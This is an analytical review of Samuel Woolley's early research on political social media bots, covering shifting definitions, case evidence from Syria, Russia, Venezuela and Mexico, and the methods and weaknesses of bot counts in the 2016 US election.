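# Samuel Woolley's early studies of political bots

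## What a political bot is

A political bot is a computer program that runs a social media account to manipulate public opinion. It may post slogans for a candidate, inflate a politician's follower count, or fill a protest's hashtag with junk so that nobody can use it. Samuel Woolley, an American communication researcher, was among the first social scientists to study these programs, and between about 2014 and 2018 he wrote essays, papers and a doctoral dissertation on them. The central paper from this period, *Automating Power* (2016), surveys their use in politics around the world. Throughout this work, Woolley claims that automation lets a few people pass for a crowd. Judging that claim requires knowing what counts as a bot, and Woolley's definition changed from one publication to another.

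### How the work began

Woolley, who had been an organising fellow on the Obama campaign, began a doctorate in communication at the University of Washington in 2013. In an interview with the American documentary series Frontline, published as *Sam Woolley* (2018), he recalled noticing many suspicious accounts on Facebook and Twitter during that campaign, and again during the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street. At first he thought people had made them to sell things. When he began to suspect political manipulation, he took the idea to Philip Howard, a professor in the department, who became his adviser. Computer scientists had already published on online astroturfing, the practice of making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support, but according to Woolley, social scientists had not studied it.

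The US National Science Foundation gave the university $218,825 for *Computational Propaganda and The Production/Detection of Bots*, a project running from September 2014 to August 2016. The team proposed to interview the consultants and programmers who make bots, build a database of political incidents involving bots, and use both to improve detection tools. A much larger European Research Council grant, €1,980,112 for 2015 to 2020, funded the Oxford Internet Institute's *Computational Propaganda* project, which Howard led. Woolley managed the project from the start and was its director of research by 2018. His research relies on interviews ("I don't crunch numbers", he told Frontline), and his ideas about bots draw heavily on those of the people who build them.

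Woolley and Howard set out their starting point in *Bad News Bots* (2014), an essay for the website TechPresident. The Oxford Internet Institute posted a notice of it on 14 December 2014, three months into the American grant. They described bots as "automated scripts that produce content and mimic real users", and listed thirteen countries where political actors had deployed them: Australia, Azerbaijan, Bahrain, China, Iran, Mexico, Morocco, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes both democracies and dictatorships, and they predicted that bots would continue to be used "in regimes of all types". The list is thin evidence, though. They gave it in one sentence, without explaining what happened in each country or who was responsible, so a reader cannot tell whether Australia and Russia had similar problems.

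### How a simple bot account works

Most of this research concerns Twitter. To make a bot there in the mid-2010s, a person opened an account and gave it a name, a picture and a line of biography. The same person wrote a script, a short program, and usually left it running on a server so that it could work day and night. The script sent requests to Twitter's application programming interface, or API, a channel through which outside programs exchange data with the company's servers, rather than typing into the web page. Kollanyi (2016) explains in *Where Do Bots Come From?* that a program could use the API to post messages, follow and unfollow users, put up pictures and send direct messages.

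The script also needs a rule for when to do each of these things. "Every ten minutes, post the next line from this list" and "Search for this hashtag and repost whatever turns up" are both complete rules, and neither requires artificial intelligence.

Running a political bot does not require programming. In his dissertation on the 2016 US election, *Manufacturing Consensus* (2018), Woolley describes a man he calls Walter, who had never learned to code and ran his Twitter bots through outside services. One such service, If This Then That, lets people assemble conditional rules from ready-made parts. Bots were harder to run on Facebook, which kept its API more closed, and some builders resorted to software that imitates a person clicking through a web browser. One of them told Woolley that she could run several thousand accounts on Twitter but was lucky to keep 15 going on Facebook. Researchers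 could also get data from Twitter that Facebook would not give them, which is a large part of why most of the literature on political bots is about Twitter.

### The definitions, and one that asks too much

In his dissertation, Woolley uses "bot" broadly to mean a program that does online tasks a person would otherwise have to do by hand. This includes a search engine's indexing software, which has no social media account and doesn't interact with users. A social bot is a bot that runs a social media account and interacts with other users, often posing as a person. A political bot is a social bot that someone uses to manipulate public opinion.

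Woolley and Howard (2016) give a stricter definition in *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents*, their introduction to a group of papers in the *International Journal of Communication*. They define a political bot as a social media algorithm "written to learn from and mimic real people" in order to manipulate opinion. Bots are one component of computational propaganda, which they define as "the assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" that people use for this purpose.

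By 2017 they had redefined the larger term, computational propaganda, as the use of algorithms, automation and "human curation" to distribute misleading information over social media. The new definition clearly covers people who run false accounts by hand, though they are not bots. It also requires the information to be misleading, which the 2016 wording did not, so bots repeating a true statement would count under the earlier definition but arguably not under the later one.

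The dissertation, too, defines the political bot in more than one way. Near the beginning, Woolley calls political bots programs "used to automate social media profiles in attempts to manipulate public opinion". Some pages later he adopts the 2016 wording, including its reference to learning. Towards the end he gives a third definition, which still mentions mimicry but omits learning.

Only the simplest of these definitions fits a script that posts one message over and over. Such a script learns nothing and may imitate a person only by using a borrowed photograph. A definition should still cover these scripts because they are common. Kollanyi describes mechanical repetition as typical of early Twitter bots. Robert Gorwa and Douglas Guilbeault offer the most useful criticism of the vocabulary in their typology, *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018). They observe that most social bots rely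 on hard-coded scripts, posting predetermined messages or copying other users in a predictable way. The 2016 introduction has the same difficulty with its own examples. Woolley and Howard mention bots that boost follower numbers, and a fake follower need not learn or post anything.

The definition should drop the requirement that a bot learn, but the simpler version depends entirely on the word "manipulate", which Woolley never defines precisely. When Frontline asked him how propaganda differs from advertising, he said that propaganda appears around elections and security crises and aims to manipulate opinion in a way that undermines democracy. He added that hidden and automated persuasion is worse than a television attack advertisement, which viewers recognize as an advertisement. Concealment is probably the most workable test in that answer, since an outsider can sometimes check it. Intent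 to undermine democracy is much harder to establish, and many campaign staff who buy followers would sincerely deny having it.

### Hard cases

A paid human troll is not a political bot under any of these definitions, because no program runs the account. Gorwa and Guilbeault recommend "sockpuppet" for a false identity that a person operates by hand. The best-known operators worked at the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, a company linked to the Russian government that reportedly employed hundreds of people to post under invented names. Journalists used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably, and some Polish speakers do the same with the two words, without meaning automation. Woolley's 2020 review of the field, *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, also blurs the distinction by giving "sock puppets" as another name for political bots. The confusion matters in practice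 because a rule against automation does not stop paid employees from posting by hand.

Partly automated accounts are harder to classify. After Woolley and his Oxford colleagues reported on automated accounts in the 2016 election, an American developer emailed him to object that he was a human being and that the software only helped him keep his Twitter account going. His account had produced hundreds of thousands of messages, most of them favouring one political side, at a rate of nearly one a second. Woolley replies in the dissertation that the man was a human using a bot. He calls the bot a "proxy", something that acts for its maker but is separate from them and may do things they did not foresee.

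That seems right, but it does not settle whether this was a *political* bot. The developer regarded the account as a reflection of his own views, so any deception was about how much one person can post in a day. Researchers call such mixed accounts cyborgs, and Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that nobody has established how much automation makes a person into one. It is unclear, for example, whether scheduling tomorrow's posts is enough, or whether a broadcaster's account qualifies if it tweets each new article automatically and an editor checks it now and then.

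The Twitter account @congressedits automatically announced anonymous edits to Wikipedia that came from the US Congress. It was a social bot in the broad sense and dealt with politics, but it was not presented as human. Woolley, danah boyd and eleven co-authors praised such bots in *How to Think About Bots* (2016), an essay on the website Motherboard, as tools for holding power to account, and warned against policies that would ban all bots. On Woolley's definition, @congressedits should not be a political bot, since its purpose was disclosure. Yet in the 2020 review he lists "Wikiedits bots" among the varieties of political bot, because their makers often use them to name and shame. This view has some support in a study by Heather Ford, Cornelius Puschmann and Elizabeth Dubois, which Woolley and Howard summarise as finding that such bots give an unduly negative picture of what government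 employees contribute to Wikipedia. But most people would call an openly labelled account with a slant a critic, and if it counts as a political bot, the term has come to mean any bot that concerns politics.

Microsoft's Tay presents the opposite problem, because it did learn from and mimic real people but was not a political bot. Microsoft was not trying to influence public opinion. The company put the chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and advertised that it would learn from the people it talked to. Users exploited that, and Tay was soon repeating racist remarks. Outsiders never had a clear account of how it learned, and Microsoft had not released the code, as OpenNews noted in *Do News Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* For Woolley, Tay mattered because it showed that other users can make a bot do what its builder never intended. Gina Neff and Peter Nagy similarly argued from the case that a bot's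 behaviour arises jointly from its design and the society around it.

None of these definitions was written with today's language models in mind. An account run by a language model is a bot as long as a program does the posting. Simple bots posted messages from a list that a person had supplied, whereas a language model also writes the messages. It can keep up an invented character through a long conversation and never has to send the same sentence twice. In 2020 Woolley wrote that the most sophisticated social bots had trouble with humour and sarcasm, but this is no longer true. The 2016 definition describes these accounts better than it described the bots of 2016, at least if "learn" can refer to training on human text beforehand.

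Whether such an account is a political bot still depends on its use. A clearly labelled assistant that answers questions about polling stations is not one. The case is harder when someone has a model write fifty comments and posts them by hand under fifty false names. No program runs those accounts, so strictly they are sockpuppets, even though a model wrote the comments. "Computational propaganda" describes this better than "political bot".

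### The objection that "bot" means too much

Gorwa and Guilbeault think the word "bot" covers too many things to guide research or policy. Their typology includes crawlers that index web pages, chatbots such as the 1960s program ELIZA, spambots, social bots, sockpuppets and cyborgs. Social media researchers use "botnet" to mean a group of bot accounts run together, while security engineers use it to mean a network of hijacked computers.

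In 2014 Woolley and Howard cited an estimate that bots made up over 60 percent of online traffic, and in 2016 they put the figure at nearly 50 percent. Gorwa and Guilbeault explain that the "bots" in such industry estimates are crawlers and similar programs that never communicate with people. The estimates therefore don't measure how common political bots are.

Lawmakers can make the same mistake. A rule against all bots would cover customer-service assistants as well as propaganda accounts, and a rule based on code might not distinguish an activist's bot from a government's, because both may run on the same script. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite ImpostorBuster, a bot built to combat antisemitism. Twitter removed it after hostile users reported it, apparently because it had broken a technical limit. They also warn that governments can use a vague definition to dismiss dissidents as bots.

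They propose three questions instead of a fixed set of categories: how the system works, what it can do, and how people use it and with what effect on society. The term "political bot" is defined largely by the last of these. This is its weakness as a research category, because an observer can often find signs that an account is automated but has to infer what its owner wanted.

Woolley had partly reached this conclusion himself. The bot builders he interviewed kept asking what he meant by "bot", and at the end of his dissertation he conceded that his broad definition had proved confusing, but maintained that the narrower term "political bot" had been useful. In the 2020 review he calls "bot" an umbrella term, quotes Gorwa and Guilbeault, and agrees that many policies on political bots fail because it is unclear what the policies cover. He is less hopeful about a common framework, because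 political bots are used in such different ways, and he lists several kinds. Sleeper bots sit almost unused for years until an election, listener bots monitor sites and report what they find, troll bots harass people, and honeypot bots attract particular users or other bots.

The list is a useful description, but it does not answer the objection, because it sorts bots by the job they do and leaves open what makes any of them political. In the same chapter, Woolley again reports that bots account for about half of all online traffic, without separating crawlers from the accounts that talk to people.

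## How political bots amplify, suppress and harass

Political bots differ from other social bots in how people use them, so Woolley's account depends heavily on his evidence of those uses. He presented that evidence in *Automating Power*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2016. In the abstract, he describes politicians, militaries and government contractors using bots in three ways. Some bots inflate politicians' follower counts to make them look popular. Others flood news streams with spam during crises, elections and conflicts, hindering activists trying to publicise or organise online. Regimes also use bots to spread propaganda.

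### Building a data set from press reports

Woolley collected press articles on political bots and coded them for "usage, capability, and history" to produce an event data set, a table in which each row is an incident and each column is a feature of the incidents. Researchers who study protest have long built such tables from newspapers. The method suits a new subject because journalists often write about incidents before researchers collect data on them.

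Abokhodair, Woolley and colleagues (2015) explain the coding more fully in *Architecture for Understanding the Automated Imaginary*, a conference paper from the same project. The team started in August 2014. For each case, coders filled in seven fields: the botnet's name, description, affected domain, target country, target organisation, suspected deployer and the deployer's goal. Three people coded each case, and the team tested how far they agreed before settling the codebook. The paper gives no agreement score, which would have been useful because identifying the suspected deployer and its goal takes a good deal of judgement.

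The exact size of the data set is unclear. The conference paper mentions more than 68 cases, but also 174 coded entries, which at three entries per case makes 58 cases. In *Understanding the Uses of Political Bots* (2015), his notes on Woolley's talk at the same conference, the media scholar Axel Bruns recorded some 100 unique cases across 40 countries. By December, *5 Countries That Use Bots to Spread Political Propaganda* (Howard, 2015), a short notice of a Tech Insider article, put the figures at more than 100 cases and more than 40 countries. All these figures describe the project's growing collection, and the set that Woolley analysed in *Automating Power* may have been a different size.

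A table like this can establish that someone reported a certain use of bots in a certain place, which was useful in 2015, when few people outside computer science had looked at the subject. But according to Howard's notice, Woolley said that more than 40 countries "deployed political bots" that year. The data show only that journalists had reported political bots in about that many countries. A report of bots in a country does not mean that its government ran them, and the project's codebook has a field only for the *suspected* deployer.

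The table also can't show how common each use was, because the press is probably more likely to report a hashtag full of spam during a civil war than a mayor who buys ten thousand followers. Coverage also depends on how free the press is. *Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022), a later study of Russia, used a database of protests drawn from news reports. The researchers worried that government-controlled media might have to underreport protests, so they repeated their analysis with other protest data and got similar results. Woolley's team had no comparable second source for bots, although their website had a tool for the public to report cases.

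Journalists also make mistakes in identifying bots. First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* describes a batch of comments praising Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, that contained what looked like broken computer code. A sociologist thought the commenters were most likely bots. The BBC investigated and found they were real people, some of whom had pasted in the code as a joke. If a researcher had classified the incident from an early report of the suspicion, it would have entered the table as automated support for Brexit.

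In his 2020 review, Woolley cites research showing that people have used the same bot accounts in one country's election and then in another's. A table organised by incident and target country could record such a botnet as two separate cases. None of the table's seven fields records whether the bots had any effect.

### Three uses that overlap

The uses of political bots can be sorted by what the person running them is trying to do. Amplification, such as padding follower counts, makes a person or message look more popular than it is. Suppression, such as flooding news streams, drowns out or disrupts what other people are saying. Harassment attacks particular people, such as journalists or political opponents. It appears in the announcement of a talk that Woolley gave at the research institute Data & Society, according to which leaders and officials in many regimes had commissioned bots to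 "aggressively attack opponents", including civil society groups and opposition candidates. Harassment is not among the three practices in the abstract of *Automating Power*.

Regime propaganda, the remaining item in the abstract, doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings because it describes who is sending the messages. A government might send them to look popular or to hide its critics' messages, and often it will do both at once. If bots post thousands of pro-government slogans under a protest hashtag, they exaggerate the government's support and make the protesters' messages harder to find.

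Harassment and suppression also overlap, since people often harass critics to silence them. *The Bots That Are Changing Politics* (DiResta, Little and colleagues, 2017), an essay that came out of a meeting Woolley led, describes bots that attack people "in an attempt to push them out of the conversation".

Woolley's 2020 list of bot types only partly matches these uses. Troll bots belong under harassment, although Woolley adds that they can also divert traffic from one cause to another. Spambots, which he describes as built to generate noise, belong under suppression. Sleeper and listener bots don't belong under any single use, since an owner can wake a sleeper for any purpose and a listener may never try to persuade anybody. The list omits the fake follower, the simplest political bot, although Woolley discusses inflated likes and comments two pages earlier. The list is fine as a catalogue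 of what people have built, but a researcher could not use it to code incidents, because the same account might be a sleeper in March and a troll bot in November.

Woolley names no countries in the abstract of *Automating Power*. The cases below come from his other work, his colleagues, and later researchers with much better data.

### Amplification: followers and trends

Making an account look popular takes very little technical skill. In his dissertation, Woolley explains that the easiest way is to have a group of bots follow the account and like or repost its posts. Proving that a politician has cheated this way is difficult, because anyone can buy followers for anyone else, and bots may follow well-known people to look normal.

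Castanho Silva and Proksch (2020), in *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, used a Twitter purge to see which politicians had fake followers. In July 2018 Twitter removed millions of accounts that it had judged to be malicious bots. Politicians had no say in the timing or in which accounts were removed, so the purge was a natural experiment, an outside event that researchers can treat much like a deliberate test. If a politician's follower count suddenly dropped, many of the lost followers had probably been fake. They tracked all members of national parliaments in the European Union who were on Twitter, and found that the losses were concentrated among radical-right politicians, especially those who attacked the EU most strongly.

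This is far better evidence than a press report because it covers every parliament in the same way and does not depend on what journalists noticed. It still relies on Twitter's judgement of which accounts were malicious. It also shows only who had the followers, not how they got them. The politicians may have bought them, or supporters or a foreign government may have supplied them without asking. The journal published a correction to the article in 2022, which is worth checking for the exact estimates.

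Twitter carried out another purge after Elon Musk bought the company. According to *What is a Social Media Bot* (2025), it also began charging new accounts to post and interact. The charge may matter more in the long run, because sellers can cheaply replace deleted accounts as long as new ones are free.

A Russian example suggests that fake followers are sometimes meant to impress an official's superiors rather than voters. Stukal and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by a Russian research centre which found that bots made up between 13 and 63 percent of the Instagram followers of most regional governors. The Kremlin had told governors to take social media more seriously, and the officials who ran their accounts often lacked the skills to attract real followers, so they used bots to improve their numbers. On this explanation, the bots were still meant to create the false impression of popularity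 that Woolley describes, but the intended audience was Moscow, and it hardly mattered whether any citizens were fooled.

People can also amplify a topic instead of a person. *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela* (Forelle, Howard and colleagues, 2015) mentions a Mexican party that paid a marketing company close to $80,000 to create 22 trending topics on Twitter, or about $3,600 each. The party paid a similar amount to promote 576 tweets. The paper does not explain how the company did this. Bots are a reasonable guess for the trending topics, but promoting tweets could mean buying advertisements.

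### Suppression: Syria, Mexico and Russia

One of the earliest and clearest cases is from Syria. During the 2011 uprising, people followed events on Twitter by searching for hashtags such as #Syria, or #Hama and #Daraa, named after cities where there were protests. A botnet began filling these hashtags with other material. Abokhodair and colleagues, summarising a study of the botnet, report that it was active for 35 weeks and produced more than 3,000 tweets a day in English and Arabic. They say it aimed to flood the hashtags, overwhelm discussion that favoured the revolution, and draw attention to other subjects, such as the protests in Bahrain and Libya.

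Tweets about Bahrain can serve the third aim even if they are true and not obviously propaganda for the Syrian government. They take up space, so a reader looking for news from Daraa has to scroll past them. Woolley and Howard's 2017 definition of computational propaganda covers only misleading information, so it would arguably exclude true tweets used this way.

It is less certain who was responsible. Abokhodair and colleagues write that programmers employed by Syrian intelligence spread the bots, citing a comment article in the Guardian from April 2011. That may well be right, but it shows how an attribution can pass untested from a newspaper into the academic literature. The description of the case also changed. In 2020 Woolley wrote that the Syrian bots spread messages in favour of Bashar al-Assad and confused and attacked the opposition, which makes the botnet a case of amplification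 and harassment as well.

Mexico is a weaker case than its frequent appearance in this literature suggests. *How Bots Win Friends and Influence People* includes it among the places where bot companies flooded protest hashtags with pro-government spam. According to Woolley's 2020 review, people have used bots there since at least 2012 to harass journalists and attack dissidents. Forelle and colleagues also mention purchased trends, so Mexico provides examples of amplification, suppression and harassment. These could be three separate operations or partial descriptions of the same one, but each source gives Mexico only a sentence or two, which is not enough to tell.

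The study of Russia by Stukal and colleagues is the most careful test of suppression. They collected about 32 million tweets on Russian politics, posted between 2015 and 2018 by some 1.4 million users. Trained coders labelled a sample of accounts as human or bot, and the researchers used these labels to train several programs to classify the rest. They preferred to miss a bot rather than label a person as one. Another program sorted the bots by political leaning. For the main analysis, they kept 1,516 accounts that they were confident were pro-government bots.

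They then looked at what these bots did when the opposition was active. One set of days had street protests with at least 1,000 participants. Another was 24 days on which 15 opposition and independent media accounts tweeted at least five times as much as usual. Only two of those 24 days also had street protests, so the researchers could separate the effect of protests from that of increased tweeting. They also picked ten ordinary days at random for comparison.

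Each bot posted about one extra tweet on days when the opposition was busy online, but only about a quarter of a tweet more on days of street protest. In both situations the bots also reposted a wider range of accounts than usual, as one would expect if the aim was to distract people with miscellaneous news. They were less consistent in praising President Vladimir Putin, whom they mentioned more often when the opposition was active online but less often than usual during street protests. Stukal and colleagues conclude that whoever ran the bots mainly wanted to control the online agenda and cared less about keeping people off the streets.

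One extra tweet per bot added up to about 1,500 tweets a day, roughly half of them about Putin. The whole collection averages around 22,000 tweets a day, so a reader might notice the increase, but it would not have buried everything else. "Flooding" is perhaps too strong a word for what these 1,516 accounts did. The true number of extra tweets could be much higher, since by another estimate there were around 30,000 pro-government bots.

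The researchers leave open who ran the 1,516 accounts. Government agencies are one possibility, but businessmen and politicians, the researchers point out, might also run pro-government bots on their own initiative to show loyalty and gain favours. This is a serious difficulty for any data set that records who deployed the bots, because a coder would very likely enter "Russian government" for all the accounts, even though the researchers who studied them most thoroughly declined to.

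### Harassment: the evidence from #thelist

Woolley's main example of harassment comes from the 2016 US election campaign. People using the hashtag #thelist threatened Jewish journalists by telling them they had been put on a list. Woolley calls this a "semi-successful" attempt to stop reporting on antisemitism in the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that was prominent online at the time. He describes a chilling effect, in which people stop exercising a right because they fear the consequences.

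The evidence for that effect is thin. Woolley cites one press article and an interview with one researcher, who had spoken to several of the journalists. She said most of them chose not to report the attack, and many stopped writing about the alt-right for a period. Woolley does not give the number of journalists or say how long they stopped. He also interviewed an activist and journalist who said bot attacks had led him to leave Twitter. That account is first-hand, but it comes from only one person.

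It is also unclear how much of the abuse was automated. Woolley attributes it to a botnet in some places and to "bot makers and political trolls" in others, and he presents no analysis of the accounts. Volume may matter less for threats than for fake followers, since one frightening message from a person who has found out where a journalist lives could do more harm than a thousand identical messages from bots. But a bot builder whom Woolley calls Ziggy considered several thousand automated accounts a much more powerful tool than one or two human trolls. That is plausible if the aim is to make somebody's account unusable, but less so if it is to frighten them.

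The journalists' silence illustrates another weakness of data drawn from the press. Targets of successful harassment may keep quiet about it, which leaves no article for researchers to code. A table of reported incidents will therefore tend to miss the most effective attacks.

Stukal and colleagues tried to measure something close to harassment. They counted how often the pro-government bots mentioned Alexei Navalny, then Russia's best-known opposition leader, assuming that these accounts would only criticise him. Mentions rose slightly on days of street protest and barely at all when the opposition was active online. This suggests that attacking Navalny was a minor part of these bots' activity. The counts provide little evidence about harassment by human trolls or threats sent to less famous people.

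### Opposition groups use bots too

In *Automating Power* and in his talk, Woolley emphasises powerful users of bots, such as regimes, militaries, and officials attacking their opponents. His own project had already found a case that looked different when, in 2015, Forelle and colleagues studied whether bots were working for the Venezuelan government. They followed six politicians, four from the ruling party and two from the opposition, from January to May of that year, and collected 205,077 retweets of their messages. Twitter's data included the name of the application used to send each retweet. The researchers counted a retweet as a bot's if it came from a service designed for automation, such as Botize.

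Only about 2 percent of the retweets came from bots. Leopoldo López of Voluntad Popular, a radical opposition party, had the highest share, at 4.4 percent in the paper's table but almost 7 in its text. President Nicolás Maduro had 2 percent, and Henrique Capriles, who led the more moderate opposition, had 0.5. López was in jail at the time, and his wife and supporters were managing his account. Automatic reposting was an easy way for a party in that position to keep its leader visible.

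The method probably misses many bots. A bot that posted through Twitter's ordinary website would have counted as a person, and Twitter released only the 100 most recent retweets of any message, which leaves out most of the activity around a very popular account. A Cuban dissident had claimed that as many as 2,500 of the accounts retweeting Maduro were bots. The study can't rule out that claim, so it doesn't prove that the opposition used more bots than the government did. It does show that opposition supporters used them. Opposition bots also appeared in Russia. Of the bots that Stukal and colleagues classified there, 24 percent leaned towards the opposition, 27 percent leaned towards the government, and the rest were neutral.

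The Venezuelan bots were also less dramatic than the ones in the news. Forelle and colleagues found that they mostly publicised politicians' public events and meetings with foreign leaders, and seldom attacked anyone or spread false information. In its *Data Memo US Election* (2016), the Oxford project wrote that people tend to deploy political bots at sensitive moments when opinion is polarised. That may be true, but journalists also look for bots at those moments. The routine publicity that Forelle and colleagues found over five fairly ordinary months seldom makes the news, so it would rarely get into a data set built from press articles.

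Some of the bot activity may not have been deceptive. Many of the most active accounts presented themselves as local branches of Voluntad Popular. Forelle and colleagues describe them as bots "pretending" to be party organisations, but also think the party itself probably set them up as part of its media strategy. If so, an account for the small town of Bejuma that automatically reposted messages from the party's leaders was more or less what it claimed to be.

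## Counting bots in the 2016 US election

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Woolley, Howard and Bence Kollanyi used Twitter data to try to measure what share of the political conversation came from bots, which a collection of press reports cannot show. They published short memos on the three televised debates and on the election. Their most quoted result is that highly automated accounts posted about four pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one at the first debate, and about five by election day.

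### How the memos counted

For the last memo, *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) collected tweets from 1 to 9 November that contained any of 47 hashtags. They classed 20 hashtags as pro-Trump (such as #MAGA and #CrookedHillary), 20 as pro-Clinton (such as #ImWithHer and #NeverTrump), and seven as neutral (such as #iVoted). They collected about 19.4 million tweets from 3.7 million users and analysed 18.9 million of those tweets. Twitter's free feed supplied at most one percent of all tweets at any moment. Traffic reached that limit on election day, so the sample for that day is probably incomplete.

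An account counted as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with one of the hashtags, or 450 times over the nine days. The 4,160 accounts that did so were about 0.11 percent of the total but produced 17.9 percent of the tweets. The election memos relied only on how often an account posted, whereas Forelle and colleagues, in their study of Venezuela, had looked at which application sent each retweet.

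To compare the candidates, the team sorted tweets rather than accounts. A tweet with only pro-Trump hashtags counted as pro-Trump, whatever else it said, and tweets that mixed hashtags from different groups went into separate categories. The pro-Trump list included #Trump, and the pro-Clinton list included #Clinton and #factcheck. A tweet that said "I can't stand #Trump" would therefore have counted as pro-Trump.

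| | First debate | Second debate | Third debate | Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2016 | 26–29 Sept | 9–12 Oct | 19–22 Oct | 1–9 Nov |
| Tweets collected | 9.0m | 11.5m | 10.0m | 19.4m |
| Hashtags followed | 52 | 66 | 72 | 47 |
| Pro-Trump tweets per pro-Clinton tweet, highly automated accounts | 4.4 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Share of tweets from highly automated accounts | 23.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 17.9% |

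The rise from 4 to 1 to 5 to 1 was smaller before rounding. The ratio went from 4.4 to 4.9, with a jump to nearly 7 at the third debate, and the hashtags changed each time. By the memo's figures, the remaining accounts also posted about 2.6 pro-Trump tweets for each pro-Clinton one, so the fast accounts exaggerated a lead that Trump already had.

For their October memo, *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Second U.S. Presidential Debate*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) collected about 11.5 million tweets and used some 6 million in the hashtag analysis. They found 7,260 highly automated accounts among 2 million users, far more than in November, when the sample had nearly twice as many users. Part of the difference may come from the length of the test period. An account that posted 60 times a day for four days and then stopped would count as highly automated in October, with 240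 tweets against a threshold of 200, but not in November.

In October the team described the role of bots as "modest but strategic". In November they announced that bot activity had reached an all-time high, although the share of tweets from highly automated accounts was the lowest of the four. They attributed the fall to the longer sample and to owners switching off their bots after the vote. But the data include only one day after the vote, and human supporters might also have stopped tweeting that day. The team released the memo eight days after the data ended, without peer review, and it shows signs of haste. According to the text, highly automated accounts produced a third of the tweets that mixed all three kinds of hashtag, but the figure in the table is 13.3 percent.

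The magazine Technology and Society wrongly reported that about 19 million bot accounts had tweeted for Trump or Clinton in the week before the election, and credited the project's website. The memo does not report any such number of bots. The 19.4 million figure counted tweets, most of them from accounts that the team considered ordinary users. The magazine's number is more than 4,500 times the memo's count of highly automated accounts.

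### Bots in the retweet network

In *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America*, Woolley and Guilbeault (2017) asked whether bots held influential positions in the network of people retweeting each other, because a large number of tweets may still reach nobody. This network analysis was the quantitative half of the paper, which also drew on Woolley's interviews with campaign staff and bot builders.

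They started with about 17 million tweets from 1.8 million users, posted between 1 and 11 November. To find the bots, they used BotOrNot (later renamed Botometer), an Indiana University program trained on accounts already labelled as bot or human. It scores each account between 0 and 1 based on more than 1,000 features, including its posting times, language and contacts. They counted any account that scored above 0.5 as a bot.

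BotOrNot scored only 157,504 of the users, fewer than one in ten. Of these, 15,805, or 10 percent, scored as bots. Woolley and Guilbeault say the unscored accounts were private or no longer existed, which is hard to believe of more than 1.6 million accounts.

They measured influence in two ways. The first, k-core decomposition, removes accounts from the network in layers. It removes every account with only one connection, then any account that this leaves with only one, until no such accounts remain. It then does the same for accounts with two connections, and so on. The last accounts left form a tightly connected core. In a network of 38,306 users who had retweeted each other, nearly a third of the bots were in layers where every account had at least ten connections.

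The second measure, betweenness centrality, is based on the shortest chain of retweets linking each pair of accounts. An account scores highly if many of these chains run through it. On this measure, 204 bots scored above the average for all users.

Woolley and Guilbeault also compared what they called the largest botnet on each side, which had 944 bots for Trump's hashtags and 264 for Clinton's. Only the Trump bots were more closely knit than chance would produce. "Botnet" here means only a connected group of flagged accounts that had retweeted each other. This pattern doesn't show that one person ran the accounts, and keen Trump supporters who retweeted their friends would form the same pattern if BotOrNot mistook them for bots.

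A central position shows that an account was well placed to pass messages on. The retweets behind it did happen, and some of the flagged accounts clearly had human audiences. But a shortest chain is only a possible route, and nobody checked whether a particular message travelled along it. Centrality also doesn't show that people would have missed the message without the bot, or that the message changed anyone's mind. The paper's conclusion that bots "did affect the flow of information" is reasonable if it means that people retweeted them, but too strong if it means that the conversation would have gone differently without them.

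Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Woolley and Guilbeault report that 15,904 people retweeted 695 bots, and that the average bot had two human retweeters. Those totals imply an average of at least about 23.

The classification of accounts as bots is a bigger problem. Woolley and Guilbeault warn that BotOrNot often mistakes organisations' accounts for bots, and give @BarackObama as an example. Yet they list @TeamTrump, the Trump campaign's official account, among the five bots that people retweeted most. People who retweeted it were passing on a message from the campaign, so their retweets are weak evidence of infiltration by bots.

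### Keen humans, slow bots and rare bots

A posting-rate threshold can misclassify both people and bots. For example, a hypothetical retired campaigner who reposts 60 election tweets a day by hand would reach 540 in nine days, so the memo's rule would label her highly automated. If someone ran 200 bots that each posted 20 times a day, the rule would miss them all because each would post only 180 tweets in that time, even though together they would post 36,000.

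Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledged that very active people might reach the threshold, that some bots lie dormant, and that probably not all of the 4,160 accounts were bots. In the abstract, they nevertheless call all the activity from these accounts "political bot activity".

The data journalist Michael Kreil tested the rule in 2019 on 306,954 accounts whose owners' identities Twitter had verified. Over nine days, 1.46 percent of them posted at least 450 tweets, a much higher proportion than in the election sample. Kreil's threshold was easier to reach because he counted every tweet, while the memo's count included only tweets with the chosen hashtags. Verified accounts also include media companies, some of which surely automate their posts. Still, Kreil's examples include the novelist Cory Doctorow, who averaged 142 tweets a day, so a high rate of tweeting is poor proof of automation.

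A classifier such as BotOrNot avoids this mistake, but when bots are rare, many of the accounts it flags may be human. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90 percent of the bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of the humans. It flags 900 bots and 4,950 humans, so about 85 percent of the flagged accounts are human, and a researcher who counts them all as bots will report nearly six times the true number. If 15,000 of the accounts were bots, about three-quarters of the accounts the same detector flagged would be bots.

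Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, used real Botometer scores to estimate how many accounts flagged as bots are human. They ran the tool every day for three months on 4,134 accounts, mainly politicians, openly labelled bots, and accounts from the tool's training data. Then they reweighted the results as if 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots. With a strict threshold of 0.76, 41 percent of the flagged accounts were human, and the tool missed about 80 percent of the bots. Scores also changed over the three months, and 27 percent of one group of bots crossed the threshold at least once.

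The error rates come from tests of a later version of the tool than the one Woolley and Guilbeault used, and it worked better on American politicians than on German ones, so the rates do not apply directly to their study. The lower threshold of 0.5 would catch more bots but also flag more people as bots.

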